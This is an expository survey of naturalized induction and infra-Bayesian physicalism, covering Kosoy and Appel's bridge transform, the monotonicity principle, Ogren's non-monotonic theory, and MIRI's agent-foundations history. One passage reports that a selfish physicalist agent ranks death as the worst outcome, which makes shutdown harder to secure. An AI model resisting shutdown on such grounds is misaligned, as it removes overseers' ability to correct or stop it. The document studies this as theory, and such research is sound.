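where $G_y(h)$ is the action that *G* chooses after history *h* according to *y*. Take the history "red room, left hand, green room". It counts only if the universe ran *G* on the red room and *G* raised its left hand there. If *G* would have raised its right hand, the memory is false, and the policy doesn't have to cover it.

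The definition concerns the logical order of experiences, not their physical continuity. By this definition, an agent that goes under anesthesia and wakes up with its history intact has missed nothing.

The agent now evaluates a policy by its highest expected loss over all the distributions that remain:

$$L_{\mathrm{pol}}(\pi)=\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\big[L(y,\alpha)\big]$$

Here θ ranges over the members of the transformed and averaged prior that lie entirely within $C^{\pi}_{\mathrm{fair}}$. The agent chooses the policy for which this number is lowest. In 2021, Kosoy and Appel called the definition of fairness tentative. Their one result in its favor is that the fair counterfactual depends only on what a policy does in situations that the policy could lead to.

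### Goals about computations

The loss *L* takes *y* and α as inputs, so it depends on which programs the universe runs and what they output. It doesn't depend directly on physical states, which differ between hypotheses, so a change of physical theory causes no ontological crisis.

Programmers could instead attach to each hypothesis a translation from its physical states into a fixed vocabulary with terms such as "paperclip". Kosoy and Appel object that this translation would be another bridge rule. For example, a hypothesis in which the laws of physics change once all paperclips are red would again have too short a description. They argue that value lies in the computations that physical processes carry out.

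For a selfish agent, the relevant program is *G* itself. It might want the universe to run *G* on an input that describes a nice bath and good food. Starting from an ordinary loss *L*(*d*) for each complete history *d*, Kosoy and Appel define

$$L_{\mathrm{phys}}(y,\alpha)=\min_{h}\ \max_{d\,\supseteq\, h} L(d)$$

where *h* ranges over the histories the agent actually experiences, and *d* ranges over all the ways of completing *h*. Suppose two copies of the agent live full lives with losses of 3 and 5. The total loss is 3, because only the best-off copy counts. If there is a single copy that dies early, and its life could have continued with losses anywhere from 2 to 9, the loss is 9. Death therefore always counts as the worst possible continuation. This follows from the *monotonicity principle*, the requirement that the loss never rise when the universe runs more programs, which became the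 most disputed part of the theory.

An agent can also care about things it never observes. Kosoy and Appel consider one that wants gliders in the Game of Life. The relevant programs calculate a cell's state from the earlier states of the cells around it. A stretch of the grid's history counts as real if the universe runs these programs for every cell in the stretch, and the stretch includes all the earlier cells that its later ones depend on. The agent then counts the gliders in the best real stretch.

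Soares's diamond maker works in much the same way. The programmers choose a theory of physics in which they can define diamond, such as one about atoms and their bonds. A history of that theory's world counts as real if the universe runs the computations that simulate it. The agent may believe that the universe consists of quantum fields. It doesn't need to find anything labeled "carbon" in its model, because the bridge transform determines whether the quantum fields run the atomic theory's computations.

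The programmers still have to write down the atomic theory and the definition of diamond. Different theories might give the same result in our universe but different results in another, and Kosoy and Appel consider the choice between them a matter of definition. They left open how to handle a theory of physics that involves chance.

The approach also changes what an agent can value. Kosoy said in the AXRP interview that her agents don't distinguish a thing from a simulation of it. Filan asked about a quantum universe that contains a simulation of a classical one, and a classical universe that contains a simulation of a quantum one. A physicalist agent can't prefer one to the other, since both run the same computations. An agent that is supposed to make diamonds would therefore be just as satisfied with a computer that simulates them, which wouldn't help people who want diamonds for their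 drills.

Physicalist agents all define their losses over the same kind of object, so two of them have the same goal when they have the same loss function. This is an advantage over Cartesian agents, whose goals are about their own actions and observations. When two Cartesian agents have different cameras and limbs, it is hard even to define what it means for them to want the same thing.

### A physicalist measure of intelligence

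Soares had wanted a way to score agents inside the world, as the Legg-Hutter score does for agents outside it. Kosoy and Appel propose one that compares a program with random policies:

$$g(G)=-\log \Pr_{\pi\sim\xi}\big[L_{\mathrm{pol}}(\pi)\le L_{\mathrm{pol}}(G^*)\big]$$

$G^*$ is the policy that the program *G* follows, and ξ is a baseline distribution over policies. The score depends on how likely a policy drawn from ξ is to do at least as well as $G^*$. With logarithms to base 2, a program scores 10 if only one in 1,024 policies drawn from ξ does at least as well.

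The score depends on ξ, the loss and the prior over hypotheses. Kosoy and Appel suggest simplicity priors for both the policies and the hypotheses, but in 2021 they had not defined one for physicalist hypotheses. Kosoy later outlined how to build one by replacing the programs in Solomonoff's construction with programs that can consult an oracle. The oracle's answers would be the source of Knightian uncertainty.

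AIXI has no obvious physicalist counterpart, because the score applies only to agents with source code and AIXI is not computable. Kosoy and Appel expect that programs with arbitrarily high scores exist once the theory covers unlimited time. Such a program could read its own code by quining, then search all policies for a nearly optimal one. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* concludes that an ideal agent is a less natural idea in this theory, and that researchers may have to settle for a measure.

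### Recovering the Cartesian cases

A theory without a Cartesian boundary should still give the right answers when there is one. Kosoy and Appel test this by translating ordinary Cartesian problems into their framework. The only programs in the translation are the agent's responses to each possible history, so a computational universe is a policy. The physical states are complete histories of actions and observations. The agent has complete Knightian uncertainty about its policy, and the original hypothesis determines which histories can follow from each policy.

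They prove that, for a selfish agent, every policy then has exactly the same expected loss in both theories. The proof requires the original hypothesis to be *causal*, meaning that what happens to the agent doesn't depend on what it would have done in other situations. The hypothesis must also be consistent with the outputs of any computer the agent uses. Together, these conditions imply that nobody simulates the agent in a situation it isn't really in.

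A similar theorem covers agents that can run other programs on a computer, provided those programs do not restrict which policies the agent can follow. Without this condition, the agent might run a simulation of itself and should then expect to have the simulation's experiences, which a Cartesian agent would not expect.

The theories also differ on problems like counterfactual mugging. If Omega makes its prediction by running the agent's program, a selfish physicalist agent counts the simulated experience, including any loss in it, as its own. Kosoy and Appel regard this as an artifact and expect that agents with less selfish goals could avoid it.

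The theorems show that nothing goes wrong in the cases the old theory already handled, but not that a physicalist agent learns faster or acts better in the cases it was designed for. Showing that would require regret bounds, which Kosoy and Appel didn't have. Kosoy expected simple ones to be possible. For example, an agent that can find out which universe it is in through an experiment with almost no loss should do about as well as if it had known from the start.

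Quantum mechanics is a harder test because it gives a probability for each result of any single measurement, but no joint probabilities for measurements that can't be made together, such as those of a particle's exact position and momentum. Kosoy proposed a hypothesis that contains every joint distribution consistent with the separate probabilities. Among these, the worst case is the one in which the universe runs as few computations as possible. In April 2022 she believed that this reproduces the usual predictions with a single universe that doesn't branch into many worlds, but she had worked it out fully only for simple cases. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* later developed the idea through examples and theorems.

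### Could a Cartesian agent discover physicalism?

Solomonoff's prior includes every computable hypothesis, but Kosoy and Appel argue that AIXI still can't learn to reason like a physicalist, because a physicalist hypothesis has to refer to the agent's own source code and AIXI has none. For computable agents, they point to a result that an agent's intelligence, as measured with Solomonoff's prior, can't exceed the length of its shortest description. A highly intelligent Cartesian agent therefore has a long description. Any hypothesis that contains this description starts with very little weight, and the agent would need a great deal of data to learn it. The same problem arises in reverse, since translating a Cartesian hypothesis into physicalist terms also requires the agent's source code.

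In the AXRP interview, Kosoy was less sure. An agent with access to a computer might find a short program there that behaves just as it does, and could then use that program to refer to itself concisely. This might lead some Cartesian agents to think like physicalists. She said she was still a little confused about the question, but that researchers would need the physicalist theory either way to work out what such an agent would end up believing.

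## 2021 to 2025: Objections to physicalist agents and the attempts to meet them

Kosoy and Appel (2021), in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, acknowledged that their theory restricts what an agent can want in a way that seems to conflict with human preferences. A physicalist agent can want the universe to run a program but can't want it not to run one. When Kosoy reviewed the theory a year later, she still considered this the strongest objection. Every solution she knew of required accepting something philosophically strange.

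### The monotonicity principle

The restriction arises because the bridge transform can show that the universe runs a program but never that it doesn't, and because the agent judges every choice by its worst case. Suppose a machine runs a program, and an agent can switch the machine off. If the agent wants the program to run, its loss is 0 if the program runs and 1 if it doesn't. If the agent wants the program not to run, these losses are reversed.

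| | Machine on | Machine off |
|---|---|---|
| What the bridge transform allows | The program runs | The program runs or doesn't run |
| Worst-case loss if the agent wants it to run | 0 | 1 |
| Worst-case loss if the agent wants it not to run | 1 | 1 |

The second agent has no reason to touch the switch, because the program might still be running somewhere else.

The same thing happens with any loss function *L*. Its worst case over everything the transform allows is equal to the worst case of

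$$L^{\max}(y,\alpha)=\max_{\alpha'\subseteq\alpha,\;y\in\alpha'}L(y,\alpha')$$

As before, *y* is the true computational universe and α is the set of computational universes consistent with what the physical world reveals. A smaller α means that the universe runs more programs. $L^{\max}$ never rises as α shrinks, so Kosoy and Appel require the same of every loss function, a requirement called the monotonicity principle.

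The agent can never rule out computations hidden at a finer level of detail. Kosoy told Filan that, for all the agent knows, something smaller than a quantum field might encode a large number of suffering people.

When a reader asked for an explanation without symbols, Kosoy described an agent that can have only two experiences, being in a red room and being in a green room. The universe may run the agent on neither input (∅), only on red (*R*), only on green (*G*) or on both (*RG*). The principle then imposes four inequalities:

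$$L(\varnothing)\ge L(R),\quad L(\varnothing)\ge L(G),\quad L(R)\ge L(RG),\quad L(G)\ge L(RG)$$

The agent may prefer either color. Suppose its loss is 10 for no experience, 7 for red and 3 for green. The loss for experiencing both can be at most 3. It is exactly 3 under Kosoy and Appel's rule that only the best-off copy counts. Kosoy said a loss function could instead add up the benefits of each experience, but she considered their rule less extreme. Under either rule, the red room can't be worse than no experience, even if it is a torture chamber.

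For a selfish agent, death is therefore always the worst outcome, and extra copies of itself never do harm. Kosoy and Appel note that this makes it harder to get such an agent to accept shutdown. For an agent that cares about the world, the worst outcome is the destruction of everything that matters to it, and adding a separate world never makes things worse. Most people disagree, since they can imagine lives and worlds that are worse than nothing.

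### Four replies

Kosoy and Appel offered four possible responses, which they listed roughly from most to least plausible:

1. Perfect physicalists obey the principle, but people aren't perfect physicalists. Evolution had no reason to make them so, and they took centuries to stop treating the human mind as metaphysically special. This reply calls for an additional theory of Cartesian agents in a physicalist universe, which might predict, for example, which of several copies a person will turn out to be.
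2. Something is wrong with the formalism. A cheap repair would be to keep only those results of the bridge transform in which the universe runs as little as possible. Kosoy and Appel expected this to damage the agent's ability to learn.
3. No agent has died before, so none can be certain what happens next. If an agent gives some probability to an afterlife, death is no longer quite the worst outcome.
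4. The principle is correct, and people should accept its consequences.

The third reply implies that people who would rather die than be tortured doubt that death is the end, but most of them would not describe themselves that way. One reader defended the fourth reply by arguing that evolution made people so determined to avoid intense suffering that they sometimes prefer not to exist, a side effect that a mind with unlimited computing power would not have. The reader called this argument hand-wavy.

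Kosoy later developed the first reply into a design for an AI that treats its user, but not itself, as a privileged observer. Each hypothesis includes a rule for reading the user's actions and observations from the physical state of the world. The AI's loss can depend on those observations without satisfying the monotonicity principle. However, this design brings back the bridge rule and its complexity penalty, so the AI might come to believe that it is in a simulation. Kosoy argues that the user would find the same hypothesis convincing, so the AI and the user would at least agree.

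Kosoy and Appel also asked how much harm a monotonic AI would do if it learned a user's preferences. They thought its choices would nearly always be close to what the user wanted. It might choose wrongly between the destruction of everything and something even worse, but it would face that choice only if something had already gone badly wrong. An AI serving several users might create a separate world for each and overlook that one user's world contains things another considers atrocities. They warned that they could have missed other failures.

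### Ogren's non-monotonic theory

In April 2025, Ogren published a version of the theory without the monotonicity principle and credited Kosoy with the mathematics. It redefines what counts as a hypothesis. A *computationalist hypothesis* Θ is a set of distributions over pairs (*y*, α), with no physical states. As before, the probabilities in a distribution may add up to less than 1. Θ must meet two conditions:

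$$\operatorname{supp}\Theta\subseteq \mathrm{el}_\Gamma,\qquad \chi_{\mathrm{el}_\Gamma}(s\times\mathrm{id}_{2^\Gamma})_*\,\Theta\subseteq\Theta\quad\text{for every } s:\Gamma\to\Gamma$$

The first condition requires *y* to belong to α. The second means that if the physical world is consistent with several computational universes, the hypothesis must allow any of them to be the true one. For example, if there are three computational universes and Θ allows the pair (1, {1, 2, 3}), it must also allow (2, {1, 2, 3}) and (3, {1, 2, 3}). A hypothesis therefore can't include the fact that 7 × 9 is 63 unless something in the universe calculates it.

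The original theory also required any hypothesis that allowed (1, {1, 2, 3}) to allow (1, {1}), in which the universe runs everything. Ogren drops this requirement.

Researchers still need a way to get from a description of physics to a hypothesis of this kind. Ogren's *conservative bridge transform* does it in four steps:

1. Apply the original bridge transform.
2. Keep only the maximal results, those in which no α could be larger. In these the universe runs as little as possible.
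3. Add every result of exchanging *y* for another computational universe, and delete the cases where the new *y* is not in α.
4. Add all weighted averages of these distributions and their limits, along with every distribution that has lower probabilities.

Kosoy's interpretation is that a program doesn't run unless the hypothesis contains a reason why it must. The example of the lamp and the one-bit program shows the difference:

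| | Original transform | Conservative transform |
|---|---|---|
| The lamp follows the program's output | The program runs | The program runs |
| The lamp is always on | The program may or may not run | The program doesn't run |

An agent now has a reason to switch off the machine if it wants a program not to run. A selfish agent also no longer has to care only about its best-off copy.

Several useful properties still hold. Applying the conservative transform a second time changes nothing, and every computationalist hypothesis is the result of applying it to some description of physics. Mixing two hypotheses gives another valid hypothesis, and so does taking what they have in common. If the universe runs one program exactly when a second program outputs 0, and the second has only two possible outputs, the universe must run the second program too. Ogren considers these properties weak evidence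 that the definition is natural.

Under the original transform, narrowing down a hypothesis could only narrow down the result. The conservative transform loses this important property. Suppose there are two computational universes and only one possible physical state, and the agent knows nothing about which computational universe is true. The conservative transform gives only α = {1, 2}, so the agent is certain that nothing physical depends on the computations. If the agent then assumes that universe 1 is the true one, the result becomes α = {1}, a possibility that the earlier result had ruled out.

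This resembles the damage Kosoy and Appel feared in 2021, when they considered keeping only the maximal results. Nobody knows how serious it is for learning, because neither version has a theorem about learning. Kosoy thinks the old principle still reflects a real limit, since an agent can learn that a program is running but can't confidently learn that one isn't. A non-monotonic agent can therefore want a program not to run but may never be sure it has succeeded.

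### Is it a fact which programs the universe runs?

The bridge transform's answer depends on the agent's hypothesis, but Kosoy and Appel suggested that rational agents might come to agree on it. Kosoy hopes to turn this into a version of Robert Aumann's agreement theorem, according to which rational people with the same prior can't knowingly disagree. She told Filan that Cartesian agents don't really share a prior, because each one's hypotheses are about its own observations. So even if an AI and its user saw the same events, only the AI might conclude that it was in a simulation. Physicalist agents don't give their own viewpoints special status, so she conjectures, but has not proved, that they would agree.

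*Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* questions one part of the bridge transform, the test that exchanges computational universes in every possible way. A computational universe is a list of programs' outputs, but the test ignores this structure. Ogren suggests listing the properties that any bridge transform should have and proving that only one transform has them all. Such a theorem would not fully answer Oesterheld's doubt that there is any objective fact about which algorithms a physical system implements, because agents can agree on a wrong definition.

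Another reader asked why the theory needs physical states, since the agent discards them before evaluating its loss. Kosoy replied that it might be possible to remove them, though not the bridge transform. Ogren's definition of a hypothesis does remove the physical states. Kosoy has since renamed the theory *Formal Computational Realism*. She says one can even see it as a rejection of physicalism, because in this theory a description of physics has no meaning without beliefs about computations.

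### Caring only about computations

A physicalist agent values a simulated diamond as much as a real one. Kosoy told Filan that people may find this objectionable or liberating. She argued that if people turned out to be a simulation running on quantum strings, they would be no less real and would have no reason to stop liking trees.

Ogren thinks the same commitment helps with *mindcrime*, the creation of suffering minds inside a computer's own calculations. A physicalist agent treats a person simulated in its processor like any other person, and it can often work out that an experience would be unpleasant without simulating it in full. This requires the non-monotonic version, since a monotonic agent can't want to avoid running a program. Ogren also warns that an agent too worried about mindcrime might refuse to run the computations it needs in order to learn. It might avoid this problem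 by ignoring mindcrime on a single trusted computer.

### Agents that don't know their own source code

The theory assumes that an agent can refer to its own source code, but people can't read theirs. Kosoy replies that if the theory is meant as advice, a person can follow a procedure that has access to its own code by quining, and so in effect run a physicalist agent with the person's goals and beliefs. If the theory is meant to measure the intelligence of other agents, Kosoy says, only the person doing the measuring needs to know the code.

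Quining is also ambiguous, because several programs can refer to themselves in the required way, and the theory may recommend different actions for different programs. Kosoy suggests this could be an advantage. In some decision problems, updateless decision theory does worse than causal decision theory, and a different self-referring program might do as well as the causal agent.

### Quantum mechanics

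Kosoy had expected her account of quantum mechanics to give a single universe. The exceptions, she told Filan, would be unusual experiments where someone takes the place of Schrödinger's cat. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* analyzed the question in detail and reached a different conclusion.

It models an agent as a policy and a memory tape, which interact with a quantum environment. The whole system follows the ordinary equations of quantum mechanics, without *collapse*, the sudden change that the Copenhagen interpretation adds after each observation. The agent has complete Knightian uncertainty about its policy, and the bridge transform determines which observations the universe runs the policy on.

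The analysis uses the original transform, which can't show that a program isn't running. The highest probability that the agent makes any given observation is therefore always 1. The useful quantity is *q*, the highest probability that the agent does *not* make it. If the Copenhagen interpretation gives the observation probability *p*, then

$$1-\sqrt{p(2-p)}\;\le\; q\;\le\; 1-p$$

| *p* | Copenhagen probability of not making the observation | Range for *q* |
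|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.86 to 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.13 to 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.00005 to 0.01 |

The two views therefore roughly agree about very likely and very unlikely observations, but they can differ greatly about those in between. If the agent measures a qubit (a quantum system with two possible results) and each result has probability 0.5, *q* is only about 0.13 for each, so the universe probably runs the agent on both results. The analysis therefore describes the theory as a form of the many-worlds interpretation, but one that assigns meaningful probabilities to groups of branches.

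The agent's choices agree with the Copenhagen interpretation only in the long run. If the agent can always get from any state to any other, its lowest achievable average loss approaches the value it would have under the Copenhagen interpretation. The two values can stay different if the first observation has permanent effects. Suppose one result of the qubit measurement leads to a loss of 0 at every later step and the other to a loss of 1. The average loss is 0.5 under the Copenhagen interpretation but only about 0.13 for the physicalist agent, because only its best-off copy counts. Several of the proofs rely on the monotonicity principle, and Ogren lists a non-monotonic treatment as future work.

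The theory also gives a clear answer in the Wigner's friend thought experiment. A friend measures a particle inside a sealed laboratory, and Wigner then measures the whole laboratory. If the friend takes the same action whatever she sees, quantum mechanics without collapse predicts with certainty which result Wigner will get. If the friend believes that her measurement caused a collapse, she expects Wigner to get one of two results with equal probability. When the friend's loss depends on what Wigner sees, these two beliefs can lead her to choose different policies. The physicalist friend chooses the policy that is best without collapse.

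This is still a toy model. It starts by dividing the universe into an agent and an environment, which Kosoy and Appel developed their theory to avoid. They asked how to define a goal, such as making diamonds, in terms of a physical theory that involves chance, and that question also remains open.

### What should a physicalist agent be able to learn?

In 2021, the theory had no regret bounds, so nobody had shown that a physicalist agent could learn anything. One obstacle is *traps*, actions with permanent consequences. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* gives the example of two possible worlds. In one, a certain first move leads to heaven forever and any other leads to hell. In the other, the results are reversed. No policy can have low regret in both worlds, because the agent finds out which one it is in only after making a first move it can't undo.

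Kosoy has since proposed that a physicalist agent should be required to learn mathematics instead of physics. If it makes a mistake in a calculation, it can usually try again. With enough computing power, it can learn what its beliefs about the physical world imply and choose a nearly optimal plan in light of them. Her design has three parts:

- The *Simulator* is a computer for running experiments, such as a rough simulation of a plan.
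- The *Learner* chooses the experiments and uses their results to write a program.
- The *Controller* runs that program and interacts with the outside world.

The Learner and the Simulator first work together for a training period of length τ, without any observations from outside. The Controller then takes over. In simplified notation, the Learner succeeds if

$$\sum_{\tau<N}\mathrm{Loss}_\Theta(\mu,\tau)\;\le\;\sum_{\tau<N}\Big(\min_{\pi}\mathrm{Loss}_\Theta(\pi,\tau)+P_\Theta(\tau)\,\varepsilon(\Theta,N)\Big)$$

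Here μ is the Learner's method for every length of training, Θ is a true hypothesis about mathematics, and π is any alternative policy for training of length τ. $P_\Theta(\tau)$ is the highest probability that a copy of the agent exists and has followed μ up to that point. The allowed error ε must shrink to zero as *N* grows. The Learner therefore has to do nearly as well, on average, as if it had known the best policy from the start.

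The Learner must be able to choose experiments at random, because in the worst case a predictable choice would make the sample misleading. A randomized policy therefore meets the criterion if it is close to a good one, even when there are so many copies of the agent that some get an unlucky sample.

Kosoy deliberately leaves the physical side effects of training out of her proposal. This conflicts with what Soares wanted, since an agent in his Heating Up game can destroy the prizes by thinking too hard. Kosoy replies that accounting for side effects is usually incompatible with the unlimited experimentation that learning requires, and that a fair test should judge an agent by its decisions, not by how it reaches them. She also thinks a Learner with no outside observations is unlikely to find a way to attack other computers. But a machine could still meet her criterion even if training overheated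 it.

The agent's beliefs about physics have to come from its prior. Kosoy suggests a prior based on programs that can query two computational universes. Such a program may output that the physical world distinguishes between the two only if it has made a query whose answer differs between them. If the prior is very wrong about physics, the agent can meet the criterion and still act badly.

Kosoy's criterion defines success but doesn't guarantee that any agent can achieve it. In 2025, Ogren called the missing connection to learning theory the biggest hole left in the theory once the monotonicity principle was gone. The regret bounds that Kosoy and her coauthors published up to October 2026 apply to agents with fixed actions and observations. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a learning theorem for a physicalist agent.

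## How researchers judge the proposals in 2026

As of December 2026, no researcher appears to claim to have solved naturalized induction. The boldest claim dates from 2021, when *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* presented a decision theory that "realizes naturalized induction". About a year later, Kosoy called the theory her best guess. She had found no new problems with it, but she had made little progress on its open questions because she had spent most of the year on regret bounds for bandits. She also thought that all sufficiently advanced minds might eventually reason this way.

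Kosoy's published theorems since then have been about learning in general, not about physicalist agents. She is a doctoral student at the Technion in Israel and leads research on the same questions at two organizations, CORAL and ALTER.

### Reflective AIXI and the meaning of "embedded"

Wyeth and Hutter reviewed several versions of AIXI in April 2025 and favored reflective AIXI, which uses a reflective oracle to include itself among its hypotheses. They called it "excellent (and perhaps underappreciated)", mainly because it is limit computable, which the original AIXI may not be. They are not neutral judges, since both also worked on the 2025 extension of the reflective-oracle results.

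They described the main limitation of Reflective AIXI as serious. The model has unlimited computing power, so it is unclear what it implies about an AI that improves itself. A real machine might rewrite its code to run faster, but an agent that can already compute everything it needs has no use for extra speed. Wyeth (2025) brought together a year and a half of research on such agents in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, where "unbounded" refers to the same limitation.

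Wyeth and Hutter were less impressed by Orseau and Ring's agent, which is only a string of bits on the environment's tape. That model seems to capture every problem of being embedded, but they doubted it was a useful theory of intelligence because it assumes so little. Their review omits infra-Bayesian physicalism and updateless decision theory, so it doesn't compare reflective AIXI with its main competitor.

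Wyeth and Hutter also questioned the field's long-held starting assumption that AIXI can't work as an embedded agent. They looked for a solid proof of it and found none, and they left open whether a version of AIXI that predicts its own actions would behave badly in practice.

Demski and Garrabrant's verdict sounds much gloomier. In 2019, they wrote that they felt they really understood Alexei, their video game player, and wanted to understand Emmy, their embedded agent, equally well, but that Emmy was "confusing". The verdicts differ partly because the two pairs use "embedded" differently. For Demski and Garrabrant, an embedded agent is smaller than its world, as Emmy is, so by their standard reflective AIXI isn't embedded at all. Wyeth and Hutter mostly ask whether the same rules can explain an agent's actions and its percepts, and reflective AIXI meets that standard.

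In 2025, Meulemans and colleagues presented their work on agents that predict their own actions along with their percepts as a framework for embedded agency, and didn't call it a theory of naturalized induction.

The most recent statement comes from a research group that Demski and Garrabrant joined in 2026. In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, Gillen writes that "Embedded Agency" is still the best explanation of what motivates most of the group's work, and that researchers still have deep confusions to resolve.

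### Publication and use

| Work | Where it appeared | Later work that builds on it |
|---|---|---|
| Orseau and Ring's embedded agent | Conference on artificial general intelligence, 2012 | Fallenstein and Soares (2014) |
| Soares's statement of the problem | MIRI technical report, 2015 | "Embedded Agency" |
| Reflective oracles | Conferences on general AI and on logic, 2015, and on uncertainty in AI, 2016 | Wyeth and colleagues (2025), Meulemans and colleagues (2025) |
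| Logical induction | Short version at a conference on rationality and knowledge, 2017 | Appel and Kosoy's prediction market |
| Infra-Bayesian regret bounds | Conference on learning theory, 2025 | Kosoy and Pathak (2026) |
| Infra-Bayesian physicalism | Forum posts, 2021 | Ogren's non-monotonic version (2025) |

Reflective oracles have the best record of the main proposals. Peer reviewers have checked them at several conferences, and Meulemans and colleagues, who are outside MIRI, built on them. They had done most of their work before they learned of Wyeth and colleagues' paper, so two teams were developing the idea at about the same time. But peer reviewers mostly judge whether a theorem is correct and interesting, and none of these theorems states that naturalized induction is solved.

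Physicalism makes the largest claim and has had the least formal review. The conference paper by Appel and Kosoy doesn't cover it. The main development of it by someone other than its inventors, *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, is also a forum post.

The field is small. Shallow Review, a survey of AI safety research, lists ten papers under agent foundations, the wider area that includes naturalized induction, and another four under "tiling agents", the study of how a system can modify itself without losing its goals. A few nonprofits have paid for much of the work. The Long-Term Future Fund supported Wyeth and Hutter's study, and according to Petillo's *Interview with Vanessa Kosoy*, both the fund and MIRI have supported Kosoy. Kosoy also put out calls for students in February 2025 and January 2026.

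Nearly all the users of these results are other theorists. Researchers have coded a simple infra-Bayesian agent, and in a small test environment it had lower worst-case regret than ordinary reinforcement learners. It also chose correctly in Newcomb's problem. Nothing suggests that any developer of leading AI systems uses a theory of naturalized induction. Resolution, the nonprofit that hosts Gillen's team, wrote in June 2026 that no nonprofit working on alignment theory had yet affected how deep learning works at the largest scale.

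### What became of MIRI's work

MIRI first posed the problem formally, but it no longer has a team working on it. In a January 2024 strategy statement, MIRI said it began focusing on agent foundations in 2013. Between 2017 and 2020, it moved its main effort to research that involved much more engineering. It then spent several years considering its options, and by 2024 its priority was policy and public communication.

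That June, MIRI (2024) announced that it was parting with its Agent Foundations team. Its leaders had considered giving the team a new focus or making it an independent group that would still use MIRI's legal and financial structure. In the comments, a reader asked why an organization that wanted to pause AI development would stop supporting research that a pause was meant to allow time for. A staff member replied that MIRI still sponsored some alignment research, but that its leaders "didn't have enough aggregate hope in Agent Foundations". The staff member personally thought it was good that the research existed.

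Another commenter drafted an open letter against the decision but changed their mind after talking to the team. The commenter concluded that the researchers would be better off in their own organization, where they could raise money and choose their own topics. That organization was slow to appear. In August 2024, *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (Demski, 2024) reported that Demski had been out of a job for a little over a month and had not yet found funding. Supporters set up a network called AFFINE for several former MIRI researchers, but it received only fairly small grants.

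MIRI's publications changed with its strategy. The last agent foundations papers on its publication list are from 2021 and include "Cartesian Frames". The entries for 2024 and 2025 are about international agreements, the evaluation of AI systems, and similar topics.

MIRI now keeps one copy of Soares's 2015 report in a folder labeled "obsolete" on its website, and doesn't appear to have explained why. The label may apply only to that copy, since MIRI's publication list includes the report without marking it obsolete, and MIRI still recommends it as further reading on its "Embedded Agency" page.

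A broader explanation is that MIRI stopped maintaining its 2015 agenda. Longterm Wiki's *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence* preserves MIRI's old guide for new researchers. According to a note added in March 2019, MIRI had updated the guide only lightly since 2015. The note refers readers to "Embedded Agency" for an introduction. This doesn't show that MIRI came to think Soares's questions were mistaken or already answered.

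In 2026 much of this research moved to Resolution. Gillen's team consists of Gillen, Demski, Garrabrant, Sam Eisenstat and Kaarel Hänni. It intends to continue in the spirit of MIRI's team and counts reflective oracles, logical induction, Cartesian frames and infra-Bayesianism as part of its tradition. Its current projects are about how minds form concepts, when an agent should trust another, and better foundations for game theory. The work on concepts is probably the closest to naturalized induction, because an embedded agent has to think in terms of objects like tables and chairs. None of the three projects is an attempt to find the scoring rule Soares asked for.

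Funding is less scarce than it was. Resolution's *Announcing our \$160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes $108 million in firm funding and another $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is a large grantmaker that considered MIRI's research in 2016 and received skeptical reviews of it. The new grant doesn't show that Coefficient Giving now views agent foundations more favorably, because Resolution lists many other research areas, including methods for supervising very capable AI systems and theories of how neural networks learn.

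### The 2016 reviews

Open Philanthropy asked twelve anonymous reviewers (four of its own technical advisers and eight outside experts) to assess three recent MIRI papers. One was about a theorem prover that can reason about itself, and the other two were about logical uncertainty. The papers dealt with two central difficulties of naturalized induction, self-reference and reasoning with limited computing power, but none covered the whole problem.

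In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, Soares (2016) quotes and answers many of the criticisms. One outside reviewer considered MIRI's researchers smart but thought they lacked the instincts of computer scientists. This reviewer was enthusiastic about the general area but not excited by the particular problems they had chosen. Another reviewer was "not extremely impressed" by one of the papers on logical uncertainty. A third objection was that methods that search through all possible proofs take exponential time.

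Soares agreed that neither paper on logical uncertainty was very compelling on its own. One described how to respect logical relationships between statements and the other how to learn from patterns among them, but the obvious ways of doing each were incompatible. Attempts to combine them led to logical induction, which MIRI published that same month, so the reviewers had judged this line of work just before its most important result. Soares replied to the concern about running time that the existing ideal models could not be computed at all, so even an impractically slow algorithm was progress.

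The more important criticism was that the research might not matter. One of Open Philanthropy's advisers expected future AI systems to be *heuristic reasoners*, which use logic when it helps but mostly rely on methods that tend to work. The adviser doubted that MIRI's paradoxes of self-reference would affect them. Another adviser pointed out that people judge their own reliability without a formal theory, and thought an AI could use the same kinds of evidence.

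Soares conceded much of this. He too expected that nobody would be able to prove strong claims about real AI systems, and that sound probabilistic reasoning would avoid the paradoxes. He disagreed with the advisers on two other points. He thought that making a very capable AI safe without a principled understanding of how it reasons would be harder than they expected. He was also more confident than they were that basic research could influence which kind of powerful AI people build first.

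### The case for learning from data

The heuristic argument has become stronger since 2016, because developers now build very capable systems without any theory of naturalized induction. A language model trains on human writing about computers, how they fail, and AI systems themselves, so it can learn that machines stop working when someone cuts the power without experiencing a power cut. Its own outputs also become part of the text it continues, so it has no equivalent of AIXI's rule that only percepts need an explanation. Nothing in this kind of training prevents a model from learning that its choices depend on its hardware.

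Kosoy, who favors theory, has given a good explanation of how imitation might get around the problem of realizability. The whole world is far too complicated to be among a learning method's hypotheses, but a human mind is much simpler, and the method might be able to learn it with enough computing power. Kosoy points out in *Vanessa Kosoy's Shortform* that a good imitation of a person would also reproduce the person's ability to cope with a world they can't fully model. The system would then reason well about a world outside its hypotheses, without anyone having worked out how to program this directly.

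She described this as a way that AI might reach roughly human ability and then stall, because researchers would still lack important ideas. Developers have since added a great deal of reinforcement learning to imitation, and their systems have surpassed human results in some areas. Resolution gives the example of an AI that disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a famous claim in geometry about how many pairs of points can be the same distance apart. Systems can therefore do original research without an ideal theory of self-modeling. But success in geometry is only weak evidence about how well the same systems predict what would happen if someone changed their memory.

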